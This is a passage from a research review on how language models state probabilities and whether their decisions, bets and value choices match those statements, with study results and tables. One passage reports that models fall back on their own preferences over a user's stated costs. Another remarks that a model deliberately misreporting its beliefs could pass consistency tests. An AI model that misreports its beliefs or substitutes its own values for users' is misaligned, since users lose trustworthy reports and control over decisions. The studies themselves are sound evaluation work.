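Calibration was better when the answer was attributed to the user. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of every question, and three of the four are always wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the average. The experiment is stronger evidence that attribution changes confidence than that the lower confidence is right for answers a model has chosen.

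To save money, companies often put many unrelated items into one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how this affects yes-or-no decisions, though not stated probabilities. They had models judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then judge them again in new random batches. For models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the new batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions about whether comments were harmful or students' short answers were correct, compared with 6 to 15% for models with 14 to 32 billion. On an easier task, rating reviews by stars, only 3 to 4% of the smaller models' decisions changed.

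A small Qwen3 model's high confidence in a grade did not mean it would give the same grade in a different batch. One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," and a human grader marked it correct. The model also marked it correct when it graded the answer alone, with a token probability of 97%. In two batches it marked the answer partly correct, with probabilities of 100% and 85%, and in a third it marked it correct again.

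Overall agreement with human graders hardly changed, because some items moved up while others moved down. A company that checked only average accuracy would miss the problem. The majority decision from 15 random batches still differed from the decision on the item alone in 8 to 18% of cases, so batching does more than add noise. Xie and Alanwar found that both the text of the other items and the model's earlier verdicts on them affected later verdicts.

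Asking several questions about the same case may be safer. When Li and colleagues put all ten of their questions into one request, Jev's answers changed no more than when the researchers repeated a single request.

### From human-like errors to near coherence

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that early chat models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways, making many of the same errors as people. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models varied their answers most for events of middling probability and least for very likely or unlikely ones, as people do. Estimating a probability from a few samples would produce this pattern, because the share of n samples in which an event occurs has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is largest when the event's probability, p, is 50%. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the Bayesian sampler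 might therefore describe both people and language models.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave much more coherent probabilities than people did in one study. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave it 78 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They ran it once for each person, with a prompt describing someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. The chances that Trump and Biden would win a given state should add up to 100%. The sum of people's answers was off by 25 percentage points on average, and the sum of GPT-5's by less than 0.01 points. People also rated a combination of events, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than one of those events alone 58.5% of the time. GPT-5 did so 18.8% of the time, and it almost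 never rated the combination as more likely than each of the two events.

The near-perfect totals were easy to produce because GPT-5 had its last seven answers in its context. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave the second candidate's chance in a state, the first candidate's was always there, and it only had to subtract from 100. People had also answered these questions close together, so the comparison with them is reasonable, but the totals don't show that GPT-5 would be as coherent if each question came in a separate conversation. Knowledge of the election result doesn't seem to explain the low error rate on combinations, since the rate fell further, to 12.9%, on questions about a hypothetical 2028 election.

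Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did use a separate request for every question, and tested newer models. One problem concerned a factory that might close, according to newspapers of uncertain reliability. Given the newspapers' records, there was a 25.8% chance that one of them was careful. The chance of closure was 11.4% if it was careful and 37.4% if it was careless. The overall chance of closure should therefore be

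0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for the overall chance and for the pieces of this sum, then compared the direct answer with the one the pieces implied. The table gives the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persisted across wordings. That estimate gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap.

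| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than 2 percentage points on average. Longer reasoning didn't make models more coherent. The two best models used the fewest tokens, and when rewording a question changed how long a model reasoned, the size of its contradictions didn't consistently rise or fall.

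GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but for different reasons. Both models' gaps varied about equally with the wording, but GLM's scattered around zero, as random error would, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's scattered around values other than zero, which looks more like distortion. Asking again wouldn't remove that part, and no single correction would fix it, because Gemini's errors weren't all in one direction. The estimates come from only 57 problems and are imprecise.

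All seven models did almost perfectly on simple problems that supplied every number. They had more trouble when the evidence came in words such as "usually" or when a claim had several linked parts. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, or about 8 percentage points near 50%, although some of that error comes from the vague wording.

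More capable models are clearly more coherent and better at using probability words. Batching also does less harm in larger models, but the largest model Xie and Alanwar tested had only 32 billion parameters. Models' higher confidence in their own answers did not shrink reliably with size, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. Neither study tested models as strong as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

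## Experiments that compare what models say with what they choose

A model's written probability is most useful if the model's decisions agree with it. A hospital could then ask a model for a patient's risk and know roughly which tests the model would order. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models for this agreement and found it in the strongest ones.

### Sixteen answers and one latent belief

The experiments used 500 cases in each of three domains. Models read profiles of patients from a US health survey and decided whom to screen for chronic kidney disease. They read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and decided whether to vote out a particular player. They also read descriptions of social science experiments and judged whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

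Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as kidney disease. The model had to answer one with a number from 0 to 1, one with a choice of five ranges, and one with a label from "very unlikely" to "very likely." The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the remaining 12 formed four matched triplets, each of which stated one rule in three ways:

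- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 1/(r + 1).
- Accept a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one.

All three lead to the same decision for a judge who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains rp − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). The expected loss is rp without screening and 1 − p with it, so the cutoff is the same. The table shows what a model should do if it puts a patient's risk at 12%.

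| r | Cutoff | Average gain from the bet | Decision in all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.64 | No |
| 4 | 20% | −0.40 | No |
| 9 | 10% | +0.20 | Yes |
| 19 | 5% | +1.40 | Yes |

Smolin and Wilder assume that one latent belief, z, lies behind all 16 answers. For each decision they fit a logistic model:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z.

Each question has its own α and β, but β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equal −α/β. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, that point is a belief of 20%, and the model acts 16% of the time at a belief of 10% and 75% of the time at 30%. A larger β with the same 50% point makes the switch sharper. If β is 10 and that point stays at a belief of 20%, the model almost never acts at 10% and almost always acts at 30%.

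The method assumes that the written number equals z on average, so the written number sets the scale. If a model exaggerated every patient's risk, the method's estimates of its latent beliefs would be exaggerated too. A good fit shows that the model's answers are consistent with one another, but they could all be wrong.

### How well the latent belief predicts new answers

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. For each of these cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions were much worse for weaker models. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

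In a harder test, they fitted the model to two domains and two versions of the decision rule, then predicted decisions in the third domain under the third version. The predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the decisions of the most capable language models.

Asking 16 questions may not be necessary. In the best models, one written probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined. If those answers together ranked cases correctly 90% of the time, the single number would do so at least 86% of the time. In weak models, the written number was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

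Weaker models' decisions also rose with their latent beliefs, but their cutoffs differed from the instructed ones and varied between versions of the rule. These models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet. This fits the distortion account, in which each format converts the same belief into an answer differently. It could also be caution, since a judge who dislikes risk has good reason to want better odds before betting. Of the three models whose cutoffs Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely. It is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model in Potash's tests.

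### The belief of a model and the belief of one run

A model that reasons about the same case twice can reach two different beliefs. In Smolin and Wilder's tests of Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, described earlier, about half of the variance in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model sampled. Two answers therefore typically differ by about √2 (1.4) times as much when they follow different reasoning as when they follow the same reasoning.

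They then asked all 16 questions after the same stretch of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that didn't. So a probability given in a new conversation indicates what the model tends to believe, but it may explain little about why one run acted as it did. To find that out, a researcher should restart the model from the reasoning that came before the action and ask for a probability there.

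Any study that asks a model for a belief in one conversation and a decision in another can find a mismatch, even if the model's decision in each conversation follows from the belief it holds in that conversation.

### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, came to a much less favorable conclusion about seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for the probability of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and had them bet up to $100.

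To check that the models understood the task, the researchers first offered them bets on a fair coin. If the market probability of heads is 25%, a model told to maximize its expected money should bet all $100 on heads. A model told to maximize the expected logarithm of its money should bet only (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one third, of it. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right.

In bets on real events, each model at most 79% of the time chose the side that its stated probability favored, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not. Each model usually chose the same side under both goals, so the bets weren't random.

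The market's probability is evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its own probability after seeing it. But the revision shouldn't change which side the model bets on. If the model's probability is 60% and the market's is 25%, any compromise between them is still above 25%, so "yes" remains the better bet.

A more likely mistake is to bet on whichever outcome seems more probable. A model that gives an event a 20% chance when the market price implies 10% should bet on "yes," because "yes" is underpriced by its estimate, but a model making this mistake would bet on "no." The coin test can't detect this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more probable. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from models misunderstanding betting rather than ignoring their beliefs.

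Pal and colleagues also gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use only when unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and readout. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend confident answers and give up doubtful ones, while the Gemini models did no better than small open-weight ones. Across all the tests, consistency correlated on average at 0.51 with accuracy on the task and only 0.17 with calibration, though both figures are imprecise because the study covered only seven models.

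### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

Pal and colleagues had to tell the models what to maximize. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that works whatever the model is maximizing. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of heart disease for each of 100 patients and, when asked separately, diagnoses 40 of them with it. If those 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 60, the model's decisions contain information that is missing from its risk estimates.

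They ran this test on GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Some of this extra information may arise simply because Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so a decision could add information as a second opinion does. Some may also arise because written probabilities cluster on a few values, as Li and colleagues found with Qwen3.8-27B. If a model writes 30% for several patients it would rank differently, its decisions can still distinguish them.

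A model should also become more likely to treat a patient as sick as its stated probability of sickness rises. This clearly happened in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on one task clearly violated the rule. Passing both tests would not prove that a report is honest, because a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

### Models, tasks or measures

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found much less consistency in weaker models, and most of Pal and colleagues' models were small or old. Weak models also did poorly in games with hidden information. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared models' moves with the best responses to their stated beliefs when their moves depended on the state of the game. Agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model, 17 above for a Mistral model and 4 below for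 an OLMo model. But Pal and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a strong model at the time, so weakness can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of measure probably matters as much. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept contracts were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, even though they could have used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. These results are compatible because the contract study tested whether each model kept to some confidence cutoff, while the penalty study tested whether the cutoff was a good one.

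Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so that answering gains points on average only above 90% confidence. A model that answers whenever it is more than 50% confident follows its confidence perfectly, but it still loses an average of 2 points (9 × 0.3 − 0.7) on each question where it is 70% confident.

A poor cutoff can also reflect what a model values. Other work by Yamin and colleagues, described in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. Suppose a model is told that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, puts a patient's risk at 12%, and still recommends screening. It may really believe the 12% figure but treat a miss as at least 0.88/0.12, or about seven, times as bad as a false alarm.

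The evidence that confidence affects models' decisions is fairly good, even for older models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to pass. Its confidence when it had to answer, measured by token probabilities, was by far the best predictor of whether it later passed. It was equally likely to answer or pass when its confidence was about 77%. The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity to resemble the pattern typical of high or low confidence. The model passed on 7% of questions when pushed furthest toward high confidence and 67% when pushed furthest toward low confidence.

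Reports that agree with decisions can still be poor probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied four models that don't reason before answering. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

The task is the hardest factor to judge. Smolin and Wilder's bets had fixed payoffs, whereas Pal and colleagues' models had to compare a belief with a market price and decide how much to bet. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on the prediction-market task would show whether stronger models have closed the gap between what they say and what they choose, or were just given an easier task.

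### Stated and revealed values

A similar gap appears when models say which values matter most. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. They ranked each model's stated values by asking it to choose between pairs of values in the abstract, and its revealed values by its choices in 3,000 written dilemmas that set values against each other. The dilemmas are hypothetical, so "revealed" here means only that the question describes a concrete situation.

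When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for most models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

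The increase makes sense if a model forced to choose between two values it treats as roughly equal picks one for some trivial reason, such as the wording. Removing those answers leaves the clearer preferences, but far fewer of them, since even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48% of the abstract questions. The later fall occurred because many models then chose a side in so few dilemmas that the ranking meant little.

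Quoting any of these correlations as the size of the gap between a model's words and its choices would therefore be a mistake. "Depends" is often a reasonable answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and a protocol that forbids it can create a preference that wasn't there. Studies could avoid hiding this by reporting the correlation together with how often models gave neutral answers.

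Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This brought a few models' choices closer to their rankings, but it often made the match worse, and it did so consistently for the Claude models. If models had stable rankings and merely failed to apply them, the reminder should have helped.

### Booking a hotel and choosing an investment

Companies already use models to make purchases, so a change of format can cost them money. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels that differed in price, review score and other features. Five small models nearly always chose the first hotel on the list. For the others, Kireyev estimated how much each model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. The estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071 a night, with $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest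 model in the same family.

Kireyev then changed the prompt for six models, for example by adding a short description of the client or asking for reasoning before the choice. Models continued to favor better reviews and nearly always lower prices, and their order from thriftiest to most extravagant stayed similar, but the dollar amounts changed a lot. Reasoning lowered Phi-4 Mini's value for a review point from $1,020 to $147, and describing a client raised Gemma 2 9B's from $70 to $215. Comparing Phi-4 Mini's value with reasoning to Gemma 2 9B's value with a client description would therefore reverse their original order. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also found that paraphrasing the question produced a wide spread of dollar values.

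Risk preferences have a similar weakness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and how much that return varies. All twelve were averse to risk, and they almost never made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But moving an option to a different place on the list, or adding a plainly worse third option, changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another.

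Such a change alters which option a model favors only when the options are close in value. In the logistic model, a language model chooses the better option 88% of the time when the difference in value is 2, and still does so 82% of the time if a change of format reduces the difference by 0.5. If the difference is only 0.2, the same change lowers the figure from 55% to 43%, and the language model now favors the other option. Buchanan and Foster had models answer with a single token, so models that reason first may behave differently.

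### The classic test on language models

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a likely win and a bet with a large prize, and also to put a price on each. None of the experiments above repeats this test, and no study has turned up that does so with a current model. *Artificial Finance* (2025) asks models a related question, the minimum amount that would make them willing to accept a lottery, but detecting a reversal would require them to price two lotteries and also choose between them.

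The original bets would be a poor choice for such a test. A capable model can calculate their expected values, $3.95 and $3.94, and use those as its prices, which would show only that it can do the arithmetic. The experiment may also be described in the model's training data. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models' choices became more loss-averse when the paper reported a stronger effect, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which encouraged copying, but a model that showed preference reversals could likewise be imitating the people described in its training data.

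Hotels would make a better test, because no formula gives the right price for a room. A researcher could ask a model to choose between two hotels at the same listed price and, in separate conversations, to name the most it would pay for each. Repeating each question many times, as Loomes and Pogrebna did with people, would distinguish a consistent reversal from variation between runs.

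## Remedies that change the question put to a model

Many of the remedies that help people are easy to try on a model because they change only the question. The broadest test so far is Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). Jhang published a plan in October 2026 and then put more than 3,000 questions about five well-known biases to each of five models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash (at low and high reasoning effort), and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

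### Counts instead of percentages

People do much better on screening problems when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. Jhang wrote 24 new screening scenarios and used 20 of them in the main test, with several base rates and two levels of test accuracy. Jhang presented each one both with percentages and with counts out of 10,000. In one version, the condition affects 1% of people, and the test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so a positive result is correct about 8.3% of the time.

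With percentages, the average error was about 0.002 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.02 points for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. There was therefore almost no error for natural frequencies to reduce. Natural frequencies help people mainly by reducing the arithmetic, which a model can do without difficulty if it can write out its working before its answer.

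Small models can still fail when the numbers are part of a story. In a follow-up with eight such problems, Qwen3-8B's single estimates were off by 37 points on average, while gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering, was off by less than 1. Qwen3-8B often repeated a percentage from the story, similar to how many physicians seem to give a test's detection rate as the chance of cancer.

Jhang tried to discourage copying by replacing the 0–100 scale with one that ended at 13 or 15. The four models tested, which included Qwen3-8B and the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, all answered without reasoning first. When the problems used percentages, the share of responses that repeated a number in the problem fell from 31% to 1 or 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points. People had similar trouble with an unfamiliar scale when they had to give odds.

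### Related questions in one request

One of Jhang's profiles describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees. He is more likely to drive a long-haul truck than to drive one and belong to a birdwatching club, because everyone who does both also drives a truck. People often get this wrong when the added detail fits the description.

Jhang asked about the single and combined statements either in separate requests or all in one request. The table shows the average probability of the combined statement minus that of its less likely part, in percentage points. A positive number is an error.

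| Model | Separate requests | One request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 |

Asking everything together lowered the figure by 2 to 3 points for the models in the first four rows, but their average error was already close to zero. (Errors about particular people can still cancel out in such an average.) The remedy helped the two weaker models much more, and their average errors disappeared.

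People seem to benefit less than models do from having related questions close together, judging by how badly the chances they gave Trump and Biden added up in the study by Imannezhad and colleagues. A model that answers everything in one response can use its earlier numbers to work out the later ones. Its answers also come from a single run, so random differences between runs can't make them conflict. Jhang's experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

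Rescaling a model's probabilities afterward may work better than telling it to make them add up to 100%. In another follow-up, Jhang asked the same four models that had tried the shorter scales for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which was true. The average error was 8.7 points when Jhang told them to make the numbers add up to 100%, and 7.4 points when Jhang dropped that instruction and rescaled the numbers afterward. Asking about each option separately and then rescaling gave an average error of 7.0 points, which was not reliably better than 7.4 and took three times as many requests.

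### Five weighted estimates instead of one

Averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy, especially if the guesses are weeks apart. Jhang tested a quicker version, in which a model gives five estimates in one response and a weight for each. Asked how likely it was that Tomasz drove a truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% in the usual format. In the new format it gave these numbers:

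| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted mean is

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%.

Asking the model for five estimates instead of one gave almost the same answer. The five estimates are less independent than two guesses a person makes weeks apart, because the model produces each one with the earlier ones in its context.

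The format had larger effects in a test of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know that it happened. Models forecast the probability of an outcome in an everyday situation. In separate conversations, they learned that the outcome had happened and were asked either to ignore this and forecast it again, or just to answer the original question again. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the second forecast exceeded the first and how far answers to the repeated question fell below 100%.

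| Model | Hindsight shift, one estimate | Hindsight shift, five | Shortfall from 100%, one estimate | Shortfall from 100%, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | −1.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | +0.5 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +6.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
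| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 25.1 |

When asked for one estimate, most models showed the opposite of the human bias, as if they were overcorrecting. The instruction to set the outcome aside affected some models much more than others. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were 48 points higher and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 4 points higher. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol probably treated the question as asking for a probability given the outcome.

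Asking for five estimates reduced the overcorrection in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. But it gave gpt-oss-120b a human-like hindsight bias that it hadn't shown before, though this test was not preregistered. It also made gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B much less sure of outcomes they had just been told about. A weighted mean can reach 100% only if every estimate with any weight is 100%, so listing alternatives lowers the answer when there is no real doubt. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, came closer to 100% with five estimates. Its single answers were so low that it may have treated the repeated question as another request for a forecast.

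Two of the biases needed little correction in the strongest models. Jhang gave models a number 1.5 times too high or too low before asking for a factual quantity. Answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved toward the number if it came from a random number generator, but moved a little under half the distance toward it if it came from a "reliable reference source." These models could already answer many of the questions, though, so a random number had little chance to change their answers. Models also didn't favor an option for being the current one or the default once Jhang said that its status had been decided at random.

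Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests on four of the five biases. Some tested the biases themselves and others tested the remedies. Jhang excluded the base-rate problems because the models had solved them almost perfectly in a trial run. Eleven tests showed a reliable difference. Only one difference, the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error about known outcomes, was clearly larger than the smallest that Jhang had decided in advance would matter.

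### What asking for weights does

Jhang's later experiments suggest that asking for weights can itself make answers worse. The same four models worked on problems that required Bayes' theorem and problems that required combining the rates of two groups. For example, if 60% of people are in a group with a 50% success rate and 40% are in a group with a 40% success rate, the overall rate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46%. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

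| What the model had to write | Bayes problems | Two-group problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| The arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2 to 3 points. When Jhang averaged the estimates from those same responses without the weights, the error changed by less than 0.1 points. The added error therefore came almost entirely from what the models wrote when asked for weights, rather than from the weighted averaging. Asking the models to show their arithmetic worked far better than asking for any list of estimates.

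The weights a stronger model assigns to possible values can be informative. In a small trial on the base-rate problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates had an average error of 0.9 points with its weights and 5.9 without them. But on the same kind of problem, GPT-6.1 Sol put all the weight on a single value in each of its 240 responses in the main experiment, so the format had almost no effect on its answers.

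Small pilots are a poor guide to which version of the format to use. In one pilot with only four problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 19 points when it listed five estimates and 7 when it first committed to a single estimate. In a preregistered follow-up with four other models, committing to an estimate first made no reliable difference overall.

### Evidence learned and evidence heard

A separate study, *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), tested how the two formats affect the way models revise a probability. For instance, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less strongly once you learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. Models judged a statement about a scene, then judged it again in new conversations with one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said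 that."

GPT-6.1 Sol moved an average of 25 points in the expected direction when it had "learned" the sentence and 20 points when someone had said it (hearsay). Hearsay produced reliably smaller movement in 13 of the 15 model setups that Jhang tested. Some discount is sensible, because a stranger may be wrong. It is harder to defend GPT-6.1 Sol's moving in the wrong direction slightly more often with hearsay (12% of the time instead of 9%).

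The next table compares the formats when the models had "learned" the sentence. Extreme answers are those of at most 5% or at least 95%, and the figures for them include judgments made before the extra sentence.

| Model | Movement in points, one estimate | Movement in points, five | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 22.8 | 25% | 14% |
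| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 24.1 | 39% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.6 | 32% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 15.3 | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 10.7 | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 6.3 | 42% | 5% |

Asking for five estimates made extreme answers rarer in every model. It also removed much of the two smallest models' response to evidence, so a company that used this method to reduce a small model's overconfidence could end up with a model that barely reacts to news. Larger models lost little or none of their response to evidence.

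The scenes have no correct probabilities, so we can't tell whether a movement of 25 points is too large or too small. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used human forecasters on Metaculus as the standard. They found that models changed their forecasts much less than the humans did after reading a news item, but the models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6.1 Sol.

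### Ranges for unknown quantities

Models, like people, give ranges that are much too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models answered with a range between two powers of ten, and their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time.

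Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence made almost no difference to how often its ranges contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. People, by contrast, widen their ranges when they have to be more certain.

Epstein and colleagues explain this with what they call a perception tunnel. They suppose that a model's training supports a full distribution of possible answers, but each run draws on only one slice of it, containing a share β of the probability. The model then gives a range that would be right if the slice were the whole distribution, so a range meant to have confidence c contains the answer with probability β × c. If β is 0.65, ranges meant to have 90%, 95% and 99% confidence would contain the answer about 58.5%, 62% and 64% of the time. These rates are nearly level, as they were in the experiment. The explanation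 closely resembles naive sampling in people, but for models it is only a hypothesis. The rule that ranges had to run between whole powers of ten may also have kept the rates level, because a model couldn't widen a range slightly.

Epstein and colleagues got better results by having GPT-4o-mini answer with a single power of ten and building a range from the token probability of each possible power. Suppose these probabilities are 55% for 10⁶, 25% for 10⁷, 15% for 10⁵ and 5% for 10⁸. Adding them from the largest down until the total passes 90% gives a range from 10⁵ to 10⁷. Ranges built this way contained the correct answer 85% of the time at 90% confidence and 90% of the time at 99%. The method resembles asking people to spread probability over bins, except that the model doesn't have to write the probabilities down.

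Epstein and colleagues also corrected the written ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does. For each of 500 such questions, they measured how far the answer lay outside the model's range. For 90% confidence, they then extended both ends of every new range by the 451st smallest of these distances. The corrected ranges contained the answer about as often as intended. At 99% confidence, the correction also more than halved a score that penalizes both misses and width.

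### Larger models and longer reasoning

Stronger models give better ranges, but even those ranges are far too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true figure only 9 to 44% of the time. The rate was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

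More reasoning had no consistent benefit. Models gave wider ranges at higher reasoning effort, but these ranges didn't contain the truth significantly more often. GPT-5.2's estimates became more accurate between low and medium effort and hardly improved after that. Comparisons between effort levels are difficult because some models left many questions unanswered at low effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner left 89% unanswered at that level because it reached its output limit while reasoning.

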